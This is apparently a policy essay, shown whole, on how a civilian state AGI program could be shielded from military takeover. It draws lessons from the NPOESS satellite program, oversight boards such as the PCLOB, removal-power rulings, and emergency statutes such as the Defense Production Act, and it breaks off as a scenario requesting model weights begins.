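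Splitting the program was also expensive. GAO thought the two new programs would probably cost more together than the joint program's official estimate of $13.95 billion. NOAA had to replace the Air Force's contribution, and SpaceNews reported that NOAA's satellite division requested $831 million more for 2011 than it had received for 2010.

On NOAA's side, the demonstration satellite reached orbit in October 2011 and the first of the agency's new satellites followed in November 2017. The military successor, the Defense Weather Satellite System, never flew because Congress ended its funding in the 2012 budget. The armed forces kept using their old DMSP satellites, and the first satellite of a later replacement program did not reach orbit until April 2024.

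### Engineering faults and shared control

Some of the program's problems would have arisen under any management. VIIRS suffered from poor workmanship and slow testing. A second sensor, an infrared instrument for measuring temperature and moisture, had a faulty calibration target and badly designed circuit cards. In August 2009 a subcontractor damaged parts of it by ignoring test procedures, which delayed the demonstration satellite by nine months. The agencies had also set a budget with only a 50% chance of covering the costs, although a Pentagon advisory panel had recommended 80% for space programs.

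Shared control slowed the response. The Defense Department's member of the Executive Committee was its head of acquisition, who could approve changes to the program's cost and schedule. GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2009) found that he had never attended a meeting. He sent the Under Secretary of the Air Force but kept the decisions for himself, so nobody at the meetings could approve a major change. His office once overruled a new cost and schedule plan that the members had agreed on, which led to months of renegotiation.

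The agencies also spent more than two years revising the agreement that set out their powers. The Secretary of Commerce and NASA's Administrator signed a version, but the acquisition chief refused to approve it. The officials argued for over a year about whether he had to "consult" the other committee members or "coordinate" with them. The 1995 agreement had required the other members to concur, but the one they finished in 2008 required him only to consider the committee's decisions.

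The Defense Department denied that its official's absence was the root cause. It complained that two senior NOAA officials were filtering what the program's chief executive told the committee. NOAA and the executive disputed this. NASA called NOAA's extra supervision a healthy check.

Of the 22 significant risks that reached the committee in 2008, 18 concerned the two troubled sensors and four concerned approval of documents. Engineering therefore seems to have been the larger problem, but shared control mattered more than this count suggests. Independent reviewers told GAO that the structure made the sensor problems harder to resolve because any agency could reopen a decision. A government manager posted to a contractor's factory said that having several customers with different priorities made it hard to make progress on the sensor. Some disputes between the agencies also reached the committee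 late. Officials studied a disagreement over security requirements for two years before telling the committee's members.

The partners also started with a very demanding design. Each satellite had to replace equipment from two fleets and add new climate instruments. The large cuts came only after a legally required review. An agency that gave up a requirement would have lost something its own users wanted and shared the savings with its partner.

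Programs owned by a single agency can also be cut. NOAA is the sole owner of GeoXO, its next generation of weather satellites in high orbit. To save money, the Trump administration ordered cuts that removed two of the six planned satellites and three of the five instruments on each one. GAO has warned of a gap in coverage, according to Business Today's *Trump satellite cuts could set US weather forecasting back nearly a decade*.

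### Was the military too powerful?

There is a good case that NPOESS put military needs ahead of civilian ones. A Defense Department official could overrule the program's joint executive committee, the 2006 review applied a national security test, and the climate instruments were cut the most.

The military did not get what it wanted from NPOESS, which suggests that it was not really in command. The 2006 cuts also removed a sensor that would have detected attacks on the satellites, and replaced an advanced microwave instrument, which the Navy and Army cared about, with a simpler one. The delays left the armed forces relying on old satellites. NOAA supplied the director, and NOAA's head sat on the committee that failed to challenge his optimism.

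Divided authority explains the delays better than military power does. The Defense Department could block decisions but could not run the program alone, and NOAA was responsible for the program but did not control the purchases. Military power had more influence on which side gave way, and it was growing, since the 2008 agreement left the civilian members with less say than they had in 1995.

The Defense Department could also wait longer than NOAA, which launched the last satellite in its old series in February 2009, while the Air Force still had some of its own in storage. Another year of delay was therefore more dangerous for civilian forecasters than for the military, and this weakened NOAA's position in any dispute between the two.

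### The dispute over military weather data

After the separation, NOAA still depended on the military because civilian forecasters used data from the old DMSP satellites. NOAA had operated those satellites since 1998, according to *Setting New Courses for Polar Weather Satellites and Earth Observations* (House Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight, 2010). But a Navy center processed the raw data and passed the results to civilian users.

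In June 2025 the Defense Department announced that the center would stop sharing satellite data within days. According to Radio Canada International's *U.S. to keep sharing satellite data, relief for sea ice researchers*, NOAA attributed the decision to a serious cybersecurity risk, while the Navy said the program did not meet its IT modernization requirements. The two explanations are compatible, but neither gave forecasters a way to challenge the decision.

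The data came from a microwave sensor that forecasters use to examine hurricane structure. James Franklin, a former National Hurricane Center official, warned in Mediaite's *Meteorologists Sound The Alarm On Trump Admin Cutting Key Forecasting Tool* that forecasters would be slower to recognize rapidly strengthening storms. The Navy first postponed the cutoff to 31 July, but after "feedback from government partners" it agreed to continue sharing the data until the sensor failed or the program ended in September 2026, according to Navy Times' *In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026* (2025).

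Civilian objections therefore worked, at least for a time, but service had already deteriorated. The National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC), which tracks polar ice, reported gaps that began in late spring 2025, when the Defense Department gave the processing a lower priority. In January 2026 NSIDC moved its sea-ice record to AMSR2, an instrument on a Japanese satellite.

NOAA sent commands to the DMSP satellites but depended on the Navy for usable data, so operational control did not guarantee it access. A civilian agency could likewise run an AI model's data center and still lose access to the model if a defense agency controlled the network or software needed to reach it.

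### One AI model with two owners

Suppose a civilian agency and the Defense Department each pay half the cost of an AGI program.

Civilian and military partners in an AGI program would find it easier to meet both sides' requirements than the NPOESS partners, who had to fit everyone's instruments onto the same spacecraft. The AGI partners could train one base model and fine-tune two versions, so that the civilian version refused requests that the military one would answer. But they would still have to agree on the base model's training data, the length of safety testing, the release date and the security rules. For example, the Defense Department might want a clearance for every engineer, while the civilian agency wanted to keep its foreign researchers.

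If the law left those questions to a committee, the owner more willing to block a decision would tend to win. A better law would let the civilian director decide any dispute over the base model that remains unresolved after, say, 14 days, and allow one appeal to a named official. The military could still propose requirements, but this would be closer to NASA's single lead agency than to equal ownership. If Congress kept a committee, it should require each member to attend in person or send someone with full power to decide.

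Delay would cost both owners money but would hurt the civilian agency more. If the program cost $1 billion a month, split equally, a three-month dispute would cost each owner $1.5 billion. The Defense Department could meanwhile use commercial models, which it already has orders to adopt, much as the Air Force could use its stored satellites. A civilian agency could buy commercial models too, but its leaders would probably concede first because they would have to explain to Congress why their main project had produced nothing.

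The civilian agency would need enough money to continue if the military partner withdrew. If the military had been paying 20% of the budget, the agency could train a somewhat smaller model, but at 50% it would probably have to stop, as NOAA might have in 2006. Congress should also require any review of a cost overrun to weigh both civilian and military needs, rather than leave the decision to a test like Nunn-McCurdy's.

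Leaving a joint AGI program would also be much more attractive than leaving NPOESS was. When the NPOESS partners separated, they divided the orbits and hardware, and each had to rebuild the rest of its system. Two owners of an AI model could each leave with a complete copy of the weights. A defense agency could pay half the cost of training, take its copy and run the model without the civilian agency, losing only its claim on future models.

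The founding agreement could give a departing owner a refund of unspent money and a year of hosted access, but no copy of the model weights. That would work only if the civilian agency had held the only copy from the start, and the Defense Department could reasonably object to paying half the cost on those terms.

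## Independent oversight boards

The committee that supervised NPOESS consisted of officials from the agencies that shared the program, so every member had an agency's interests to protect. The members of an independent board work for none of the agencies they supervise. In a state AGI program, such a board could decide whether the charter permits a transfer of weights or a new military use. Its members would need access to classified material and would sometimes have to refuse something a President wanted.

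### What gives a board power

| Feature | What a strong board has | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Members with relevant expertise, confirmed by the Senate | The President fills the board with allies |
| Fixed terms | Staggered terms longer than a President's | One President replaces everyone at once |
| Removal protection | Dismissal only for stated causes | Members who object can lose their jobs |
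| Quorum | A minimum number of members for any official act | One or two remaining members act for the whole board |
| Budget | Its own appropriation from Congress | The agency under review can starve it of staff |
| Clearances | A deadline for granting them | Agencies delay an inquiry by delaying the paperwork |
| Access to records | A legal right to documents, logs and staff | The board learns only what agencies choose to tell it |
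| Authority | Power to block an action | Agencies hear the advice and carry on |

A quorum rule can also hurt a board, because a President can stop its work by leaving seats empty or firing members. Agencies that may act unless the board objects can then go ahead without its review, while those that need its approval first must wait until it has a quorum again.

### The 2025 proposal for a binding board

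Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian-led expert board whose decisions Congress would make binding. The project would need the board's approval to start training runs at a new level of computing power, widen a system's permissions, or use a new model for research inside the project. Technical staff would first present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in a particular setting. The board would need a supermajority to let the model continue, but only a simple majority for minor, reversible decisions.

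Hastings-Woodhouse takes the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a model for choosing the members of an AGI oversight board. The safety board oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites and has up to five members, all confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety. The department must give the board access and answer its recommendations, but it can reject them. She wants the AGI board to have more authority, closer to that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for reactors.

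Her board would not enforce a civil-military boundary. She limits it to technical safety as far as possible and leaves strategic uses of AI to others, partly to avoid concentrating power in a few experts. She concedes that the two subjects overlap. The board could certify a model as safe and then have no say in whether the Pentagon gets the weights.

Congress could add that task by requiring the board's approval for any transfer of weights to a defense or intelligence agency, any large military fine-tuning job and any new class of military use. To respect her concern about power, the law should limit the board to deciding whether the charter permits the request, and leave judgments about strategy to elected officials.

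The new task would also change who should sit on the board. Suppose the air force wants the weights for a base with an unreliable connection, and the charter allows transfers only where hosted access is impossible. An AI safety expert could assess the risk of theft. Someone who has run military networks would be better at judging whether the base could manage with a hosted service on an isolated network, and a lawyer would have to interpret "impossible" in the charter.

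### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the nearest American precedent for having civilians with clearances check on security agencies. Congress created it in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission's report, to see that counterterrorism measures respected privacy and civil liberties.

Congress first put the board inside the Executive Office of the President, where members served at the President's pleasure. In May 2007, board member Lanny Davis resigned after White House officials heavily edited the board's first report to Congress. Later that year, Congress re-established the board as an agency outside the White House. Its full-time chairman and four part-time members serve staggered six-year terms and need Senate confirmation, according to Reason.

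The new board then sat empty for more than four years. The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the Senate did not confirm enough replacements for a quorum until August 2012. The full-time chairman arrived in May 2013, just before Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much the National Security Agency was collecting.

The board did its most influential work in 2014. In January a three-member majority concluded that the agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records had no adequate basis in law. They also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In July the board judged a different program, aimed at foreigners abroad, to be largely lawful and valuable, so it was not simply hostile to the agencies. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The board deserves only part of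 the credit, since a federal appeals court had also ruled against the program and the leaks had caused a public outcry. But the board had read the classified files and could tell legislators that the program's benefits were small.

The board lost its quorum again in January 2017 and did not regain it until October 2018. It therefore lacked a quorum for more than half of the time between January 2008 and October 2018. None of these gaps required a President to fire a member. One came while Congress was debating whether to renew a major surveillance law, and *Key Government Privacy Watchdog Muzzled During Surveillance Debate*, published by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, described the board as "effectively muzzled".

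### The removals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, a White House official emailed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board telling them to resign within two days or be removed. Trump then fired all three Democrats. Only one member remained, the Republican Beth Williams, so the board lacked a quorum and could not take on new projects, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*.

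Williams said the board was still "open for business". In remarks published in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, she noted that the staff had produced recommendations on CIA activity during an earlier period without a quorum, in 2021 and 2022. Staff can finish existing work without a quorum, but they cannot vote to open a new inquiry.

Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The board's statute doesn't mention removal, so they had to argue that Congress had implicitly protected them from being fired. Judge Reggie Walton agreed in May 2025 and ordered their return. He reasoned that without this protection the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", in a passage quoted by the National Law Review.

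Six weeks later, the appeals court suspended his order. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) explains that Congress must use very clear language to limit a President's removal power. Courts have inferred a limit only for bodies that decide cases, but this board analyzes policy and gives advice. The judges also rejected the argument that the removals would leave the board without a quorum, because the Supreme Court had let Trump keep members of two other boards out of office despite similar arguments.

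Both sides found support in Congress's 2007 refounding of the board. The Democratic members' lawyer told the appeals court that Congress had moved the board out of the Executive Office and deleted the clause saying that members served at the President's pleasure (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). The Justice Department replied that Congress would hardly have rewritten the statute so thoroughly and left such an important protection unstated (MLex, *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*, 2025). The deletion must have meant something, but the government's argument is stronger, because Congress could have copied explicit removal protection from plenty of existing statutes and did not.

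The court put the case on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* and did not hear argument until 17 November 2026, almost 22 months after the removals. No ruling had appeared by early December. Felten could not return to his seat even if he won, because Judge Walton's order allowed him to serve until 29 January 2026 at the latest, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

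### Inspectors general and the Intelligence Oversight Board

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, an internal investigator who can read the agency's records, issue subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for an AGI project, with technical expertise that ordinary ones lack. Congress has created special inspectors general before, including one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

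A President may remove an inspector general but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's, without meeting these requirements. Security Boulevard's *In Defense of Oversight* (2025) argued that firing watchdogs this way probably violated the separation of powers, because Congress had set the terms for their removal. In September 2025 a federal judge found that Trump had broken the notice law but declined to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, since he could give proper notice and fire them again a month later.

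The Secretary of Defense can stop the department's inspector general from investigating intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans if he thinks national security requires it, though Congress must be told. That rule would not apply to a civilian agency's inspector general, who would, however, have no authority to investigate what happened to a model's weights once the Pentagon had them.

The Intelligence Oversight Board depends even more on the President. It reviews reports of intelligence activities that may be illegal. A presidential order established it, the President picks its members from his own intelligence advisory board, and it reports to him. The board can help a President who wants to know what the agencies are doing, but it offers no protection if he ordered the activity himself. He could also abolish it with another order.

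### The law of removal

The Constitution sets out how Presidents appoint senior officials, but impeachment is the only means of removing them that it mentions. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a President could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Congress had allowed the removal of commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The justices upheld this limit because they considered the commission's work mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Congress relied on that exception to create dozens of independent commissions.

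The Supreme Court later narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from removal by the President. In 2010 it rejected a double layer of protection, in which officials could be removed only for cause, and only by other officials whom the President could not freely remove. In 2020 it struck down removal protection for the sole director of an agency.

Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, without claiming that they had done anything wrong. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, won in the lower courts, which considered *Humphrey's Executor* binding. The Supreme Court took the case before the appeals court had finished with it and ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the commission exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases against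 businesses and sues in the government's name, so the president must be able to remove its members at will. The Court also overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

The Court didn't define the limits of executive power or decide whether Congress can protect judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. It also distinguished the Federal Reserve because it resembles the early Banks of the United States. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices ruled 5–4 that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continues, according to Texas Standard.

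Other boards have already tried to use the Federal Reserve exception. *DC Circ. Weighs Fed-Like Shield For Fired NCUA Members* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on the day of the privacy board's hearing, the D.C. Circuit also heard from two fired members of the board that regulates credit unions. Credit unions are at least financial institutions, whereas an AGI board would have no comparable history to rely on.

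### The case for presidential control

The majority's argument is strong when applied to an AGI program. Under the Constitution, the President alone holds the executive power and needs subordinates to exercise it. If he can't dismiss them, voters can't fairly blame him for what they do. Roberts also argues that "independent" agencies tend to remain political, because they become more responsive to Congress when the President doesn't control them.

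A board of five experts could refuse to release a model that might help American forces under attack. If the refusal is a mistake, soldiers may die because of people whom voters didn't elect and can't remove. The experts may also have ties to the AI industry, or share a view of AI risk that most voters reject.

The three dissenting justices thought the history was much less clear than Roberts did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the dissenters noted that the framers did not debate removal at the Constitutional Convention and that Congress had relied on independent agencies since 1887. They also asked why monetary policy alone should justify an exception.

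Elections are limited as a safeguard for a firewall because voters can't punish a transfer of model weights that they don't know about, and electing new officials would not get the copied weights back. This is a good argument for a board that can inspect the program and report to the public, but a weaker one for giving the board a veto that no elected official can overrule. The objection that a board is undemocratic is weaker if the board only applies limits that Congress has written.

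### What is left for a new board

After *Slaughter*, Congress can probably give an AGI board binding authority or secure tenure, but not both. A board that approves training runs and transfers would be directing an executive program. The President could probably remove its members at will, even though the Court mostly discussed power over private parties and this board would supervise another part of the government. Control over what executive agencies do is close to the center of a President's job, and control over what the armed forces receive is even closer.

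A board that only investigates has a better chance in court. The Court noted that investigating and gathering information may merely help Congress legislate, and Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The privacy board's experience suggests that the law should state the removal protection explicitly. The board's legal case would be stronger still if it sat outside the executive branch and reported only to Congress.

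Congress should also plan for the possibility that the courts strike down the clause limiting the President's power to remove board members. Roberts pointed out that when the justices find a removal clause unconstitutional, they usually strike out that clause and leave the rest of the law in force. An AGI board would then keep its veto, but the President could replace the members who used it. The founding law could state that if the removal clause is struck down, the board loses its power to approve transfers of weights, and any further transfer needs a new act of Congress. The President would then find transfers harder to obtain after winning the lawsuit.

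### A board that answers to Congress

Congress already has a powerful investigator in the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that documented the failure of the NPOESS weather satellite program. Only Congress can remove its head, the Comptroller General, who serves a 15-year term. The President could not dismiss the members of an AGI board built on this model.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. A law could therefore require the administration to notify a board whose members Congress can remove and to wait before transferring model weights, but it probably couldn't require the board's consent.

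The board might also have trouble getting documents. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not for records about activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The AGI board's founding law would have to give it a broader right to military accounts, queries and transfer logs. The President would also have some influence over the board if Congress copied GAO's appointment process, because the President nominates the Comptroller General. In November 2026, Trump's nominee, Eric Ueland, was before a Senate committee (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Nominations*, 2026).

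### Suspending transfers when the board is empty

When the privacy board lost its quorum, surveillance continued without its oversight. An AGI law could instead forbid any transfer of model weights to a defense or intelligence agency without its oversight board's recorded approval, so losing a quorum would block transfers. The President could still fire the board's members, but that would not permit a transfer.

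A supermajority rule is harder to get around by firing board members if it counts every seat, including vacant ones. Suppose a transfer needs the approval of four-fifths of a five-member board, and it fails because only three members favor it. If the law counts only members in office, the President can fire the two opponents and win the next vote 3–0. If the law requires four votes regardless of vacancies, he is still one vote short after firing them. He must then get the Senate to confirm another supporter, or appoint one temporarily during a long enough Senate recess.

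The Congressional Research Service lists quorum and supermajority rules among the options still open to Congress after *Slaughter*, and notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies act. A President might still object that a freeze on transfers interfered with his command of the armed forces, so the rule might not survive.

Officials can also get around a quorum requirement. The Consumer Product Safety Commission normally needs three members for a quorum, though two are enough for a six-month period. During such a period, in August 2025, its two remaining members delegated nearly all the commission's authority to the chairman. The other member then left, and the chairman ran the agency alone for nearly a year, according to Mondaq's *No Quorum No More?* (2026). An AGI law should therefore forbid the board from delegating its vote on transfers.

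Whether the Senate resists depends on which party controls it. At the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, Trump fired two Democrats and nominated a third Republican in a row. Hindustan Times' *Trump nominates DOJ official to EEOC seat left vacant after Democrat’s firing* predicted that the Republican Senate would confirm the nominee, while leading Democrats vowed to block further nominees after taking control in January. If the President's party has a firm majority, the Senate may quickly confirm the fourth vote he needs for a transfer.

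Conversely, a hostile Senate could keep the board empty and deny the military something it needed. Limiting the freeze to weights would reduce the harm, because the armed forces could keep using the hosted service. Extending it to training runs, as a safety board might want, would let the same senators halt the whole program.

### Courts

A President cannot fire ordinary federal judges, who hold office for life. Congress could ask them to approve transfers to the military in secret, much as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance. But that court's work resembles issuing search warrants, which judges have long done. Deciding whether the air force should receive a model looks more like running a program, and judges might refuse the job as outside their constitutional role. A specialized court without life tenure would avoid that problem, but its independence would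 depend on whether the President could fire its judges, a question *Slaughter* left open.

Courts are better suited to deciding whether a transfer broke the law, provided someone has the right to sue. Two departments under one President would struggle to sue each other. An engineer facing dismissal for refusing an order to export the weights would have a personal stake, so the founding law could let her challenge the order. The law should also pause the transfer until the court rules, and set a short deadline for the ruling. Without a pause, at the pace of the privacy board's case, the military would have had the weights for almost two years before the appeals court heard argument.

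## Emergency powers that could override a charter

Suspending a transfer until a court rules helps only if the President has broken the law, and often he won't have. A state AGI program already belongs to the executive branch. Its director takes orders from the President, and the government owns its weights. If the program's founding law doesn't forbid military work, the President may not need emergency powers to order it.

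The Space Act let the President decide which activities counted as defense. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further by allowing him to direct the civilian agency to deliver weapons to the Defense Department "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense". Neither power depends on a war or a declared emergency. A charter that doesn't mention military use also allows for it, because federal agencies may generally help each other and the President can tell them to.

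### When a prohibition binds the President

The leading case on presidential power in a crisis is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and President Truman feared a shortage of steel for weapons. He ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents that power in labor disputes.

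The standard test that courts now use comes from a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a President's power over a subject depends on what Congress has done about it.

| What Congress has done | The President's power | An AGI charter with this effect |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | At its greatest | "The agency shall supply its systems to defense agencies as the President directs" |
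| Stayed silent | Uncertain | No mention of military use |
| Forbidden the action | "At its lowest ebb" | "The agency shall not supply its systems to any armed force" |

When Congress has forbidden something, the President can lawfully do it only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit. If Congress has said nothing, he would have a stronger case for redirecting a state AGI program than Truman had for seizing private property, because he would be giving orders to his subordinates about government property.

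An express ban on supplying the military would have a good chance of binding the president. The Constitution lets Congress control spending, dispose of federal property and make rules for the armed forces, and all three powers support the ban. Congress has successfully limited military action before. During an undeclared naval war with France, it authorized the Navy to seize American ships only if they were sailing to French ports. A captain following broader presidential orders seized a ship coming from a French port, and in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court held him liable.

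Presidents sometimes win in court against an explicit statute, as Trump did when the Supreme Court let him fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. His lawyers could argue that a commander in chief must be free to choose the tools his forces use in a war. No court has ruled on that argument for an AI model.

### Declaring a national emergency

A declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 activates only powers that other statutes give the President. There are well over a hundred of these powers, and he must name the ones he intends to use. The Act does not define an emergency.

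One emergency power lets the Secretary of Defense spend unused construction money on military building projects. Trump used it for border barriers in 2019, and a President could use it to build a military data center. But none of the better-known emergency powers lets a President order a civilian agency to break its own charter.

The Act's time limit is weak. An emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, and presidents have been renewing Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran for more than 45 years. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution, as Trump did both times Congress voted to end the border emergency in 2019.

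### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 does not require a declared emergency. Under Title I, the President can make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other orders when he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To control how a material reaches the civilian market, he must also find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supplies. Title III lets him use loans, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand production.

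"National defense" covers a great deal in practice. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the recipients include a natural gas pipeline to New York ($42 million) and 13 coal-fired power plants (up to $425 million). For the pipeline, officials relied on a presidential finding that natural gas capacity is critical to American defense operations. A President could easily make a similar finding about AI.

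The Act could help create a state program. Participants in the 2025 forecasting workshop estimated a 3% chance that the government would legally compel a company to build the first system of the kind they considered. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use the Act to monopolize the computing needed for large training runs, effectively banning rival projects. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

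The Act would affect an existing civilian program mainly through its suppliers. The Pentagon could place a priority order for chips the program was waiting for, or for computing time at the cloud company that hosts its model. The program would then have to wait, even though nobody had changed its charter. The Act also protects a company from damages and penalties for obeying an order issued under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company ordered to copy the model's weights would therefore have little reason to refuse.

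Priority orders do not let the government seize property outright. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would limit the President's use of Title I priority powers to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. The condition would be easy to meet, since the President declares national emergencies himself. The bill might do more for oversight by removing an exception that lets the President skip required notices to Congress about large loans during a national emergency.

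The Defense Production Act was still in force in early December 2026, but most of its powers were due to expire within days unless Congress renewed them. The annual defense policy law of December 2025 had extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that the stopgap funding law Trump signed in early September extended them again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft, gives the new expiry date as 11 December, the day the stopgap funding also ends. Congress had not agreed on another extension by 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

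Parts of the Defense Production Act would stay in force during a lapse. When it lapsed in autumn 2025, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, but Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* argues that they could still place new orders under some existing ones. The provision protecting companies from liability never expires, nor does the one on voluntary agreements, which lets the government bring competing companies together to plan for defense needs. In June, during the war with Iran, Trump authorized the Defense Secretary to use the voluntary agreements provision for munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

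An earlier lapse of the Defense Production Act, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the whole Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush instead used older statutes, including the Selective Service Act, to give military orders priority. So a charter that blocks only the Defense Production Act would leave other statutes available for the same purpose.

### Economic sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, requires a declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least largely from abroad. The President can then block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreigner has an interest. The President can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from those involved in an attack.

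The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would not help the Pentagon get model weights that the American government already owns. It would matter more in a program with foreign partners, because the President could use it to freeze a partner's share or stop payments to that partner. Courts also read the act more narrowly than presidents do. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs, about a year after Trump first used it to impose them.

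### Moving agencies by presidential order

In both world wars, Congress let the President rearrange the executive branch for the duration. The Overman Act of May 1918 allowed Woodrow Wilson to move offices and duties from one agency to another. Within weeks he had moved poison gas research from the civilian Bureau of Mines to the Army, although the bureau's director had wanted to keep it.

The First War Powers Act of December 1941 gave Franklin Roosevelt similar authority. In February 1942 he moved most of the work of the civilian bureau that inspected merchant ships to the Coast Guard, which was then part of the Navy.

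Both laws were temporary, and Congress expected the rearranged functions to return to their old agencies after the war. But Congress made the Army's chemical service permanent in 1920, and the Coast Guard kept ship inspection when it went back to a civilian department after the Second World War. A wartime transfer can therefore outlast the law that permitted it once people have built an organization around the new arrangement.

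In peacetime, presidents used to reorganize agencies by sending plans to Congress, as President Nixon did to create NOAA in 1970. That authority lapsed at the end of 1984, and Congress turned down later requests to revive it, including one from President Obama. A President therefore needs a new law to move an agency that Congress has placed in a civilian department, but not to move a program that exists only by executive order. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission began with such an order, so another order could change who directs much of its work.

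### Borrowed services and secret inventions

Agencies can also help the military without being transferred. Under the Economy Act of 1932, one agency may order goods or services from another and pay the cost. The ordering agency must have the money and consider the order in the government's interest, and a private company must not be able to fill the order as conveniently or cheaply. Agencies use the same law to lend each other staff.

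For getting work out of an AGI program, an ordinary Economy Act order is more useful to the Pentagon than most emergency powers. The Pentagon could order a fine-tuned model and pay for the engineers' time. But the Act does not let an agency do work for others that its own law forbids, so a clear ban in the charter would block the order.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the head of the patent office must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency believes that publishing the patent application would harm national security. An order normally lasts up to a year and can be renewed, but a war or declared emergency can prolong it. The inventor can seek compensation.

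A secrecy order on a patent application could prevent a civilian program from publishing a more efficient training method, even if its charter required openness. The order would not give the military a copy of the model. The program could avoid most such orders by not applying for patents, though classification rules might still block publication.

### Civilian bodies with a planned military role

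For three uniformed services outside the Defense Department, Congress has written the route into military service in advance.

| Service | Trigger | What changes | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard, in the Department of Homeland Security | The President directs it, or Congress does in a declaration of war | The whole service operates as part of the Navy | When the President orders it back |
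| NOAA officer corps, in the Commerce Department | The President judges that there is a sufficient national emergency | Officers, ships, equipment and stations of his choice pass to a military department | When he considers the emergency over |
| Public Health Service officer corps, in the health department | War, or a proclaimed emergency involving national defense | The President may declare the corps a military service | With the war or emergency, or sooner if he decides |

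The Coast Guard is a special case because it is legally an armed force even in peacetime. It joined the Navy in April 1917. The President could transfer it without waiting for a war, and it joined the Navy again on 1 November 1941, five weeks before Pearl Harbor.

NOAA's officer corps began in the Coast and Geodetic Survey, which mapped the American coastline. Congress passed the original transfer law in 1917, and the armed forces took many of the survey's officers in both world wars. The law required the receiving department to pay the costs and return what it had taken. The Public Health Service became a military service in 1945 and remained one until 1952. Its officers could come under military law while still working for the health service.

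These laws have advantages. Staff know before they join that they might serve in a war, and Congress decides in peacetime what can be transferred and who pays. If an AGI charter had a similar clause, a court might also conclude that Congress meant it to be the only route to military control.

The clause is weak because the President decides when to use it and, in practice, when to stop. The duty to return property also gives almost no protection for AI, because a defense agency could return the weights and keep a copy. An AGI clause could allow the military to borrow staff and computing time but forbid it to copy the model.

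### A request for the weights

Suppose a charter says that the agency "shall not conduct weapons work". On Monday the President declares an emergency after cyberattacks on the power grid. On Tuesday the Secretary of Defense sends the agency a classified letter asking for a copy of the weights to run on a military network.

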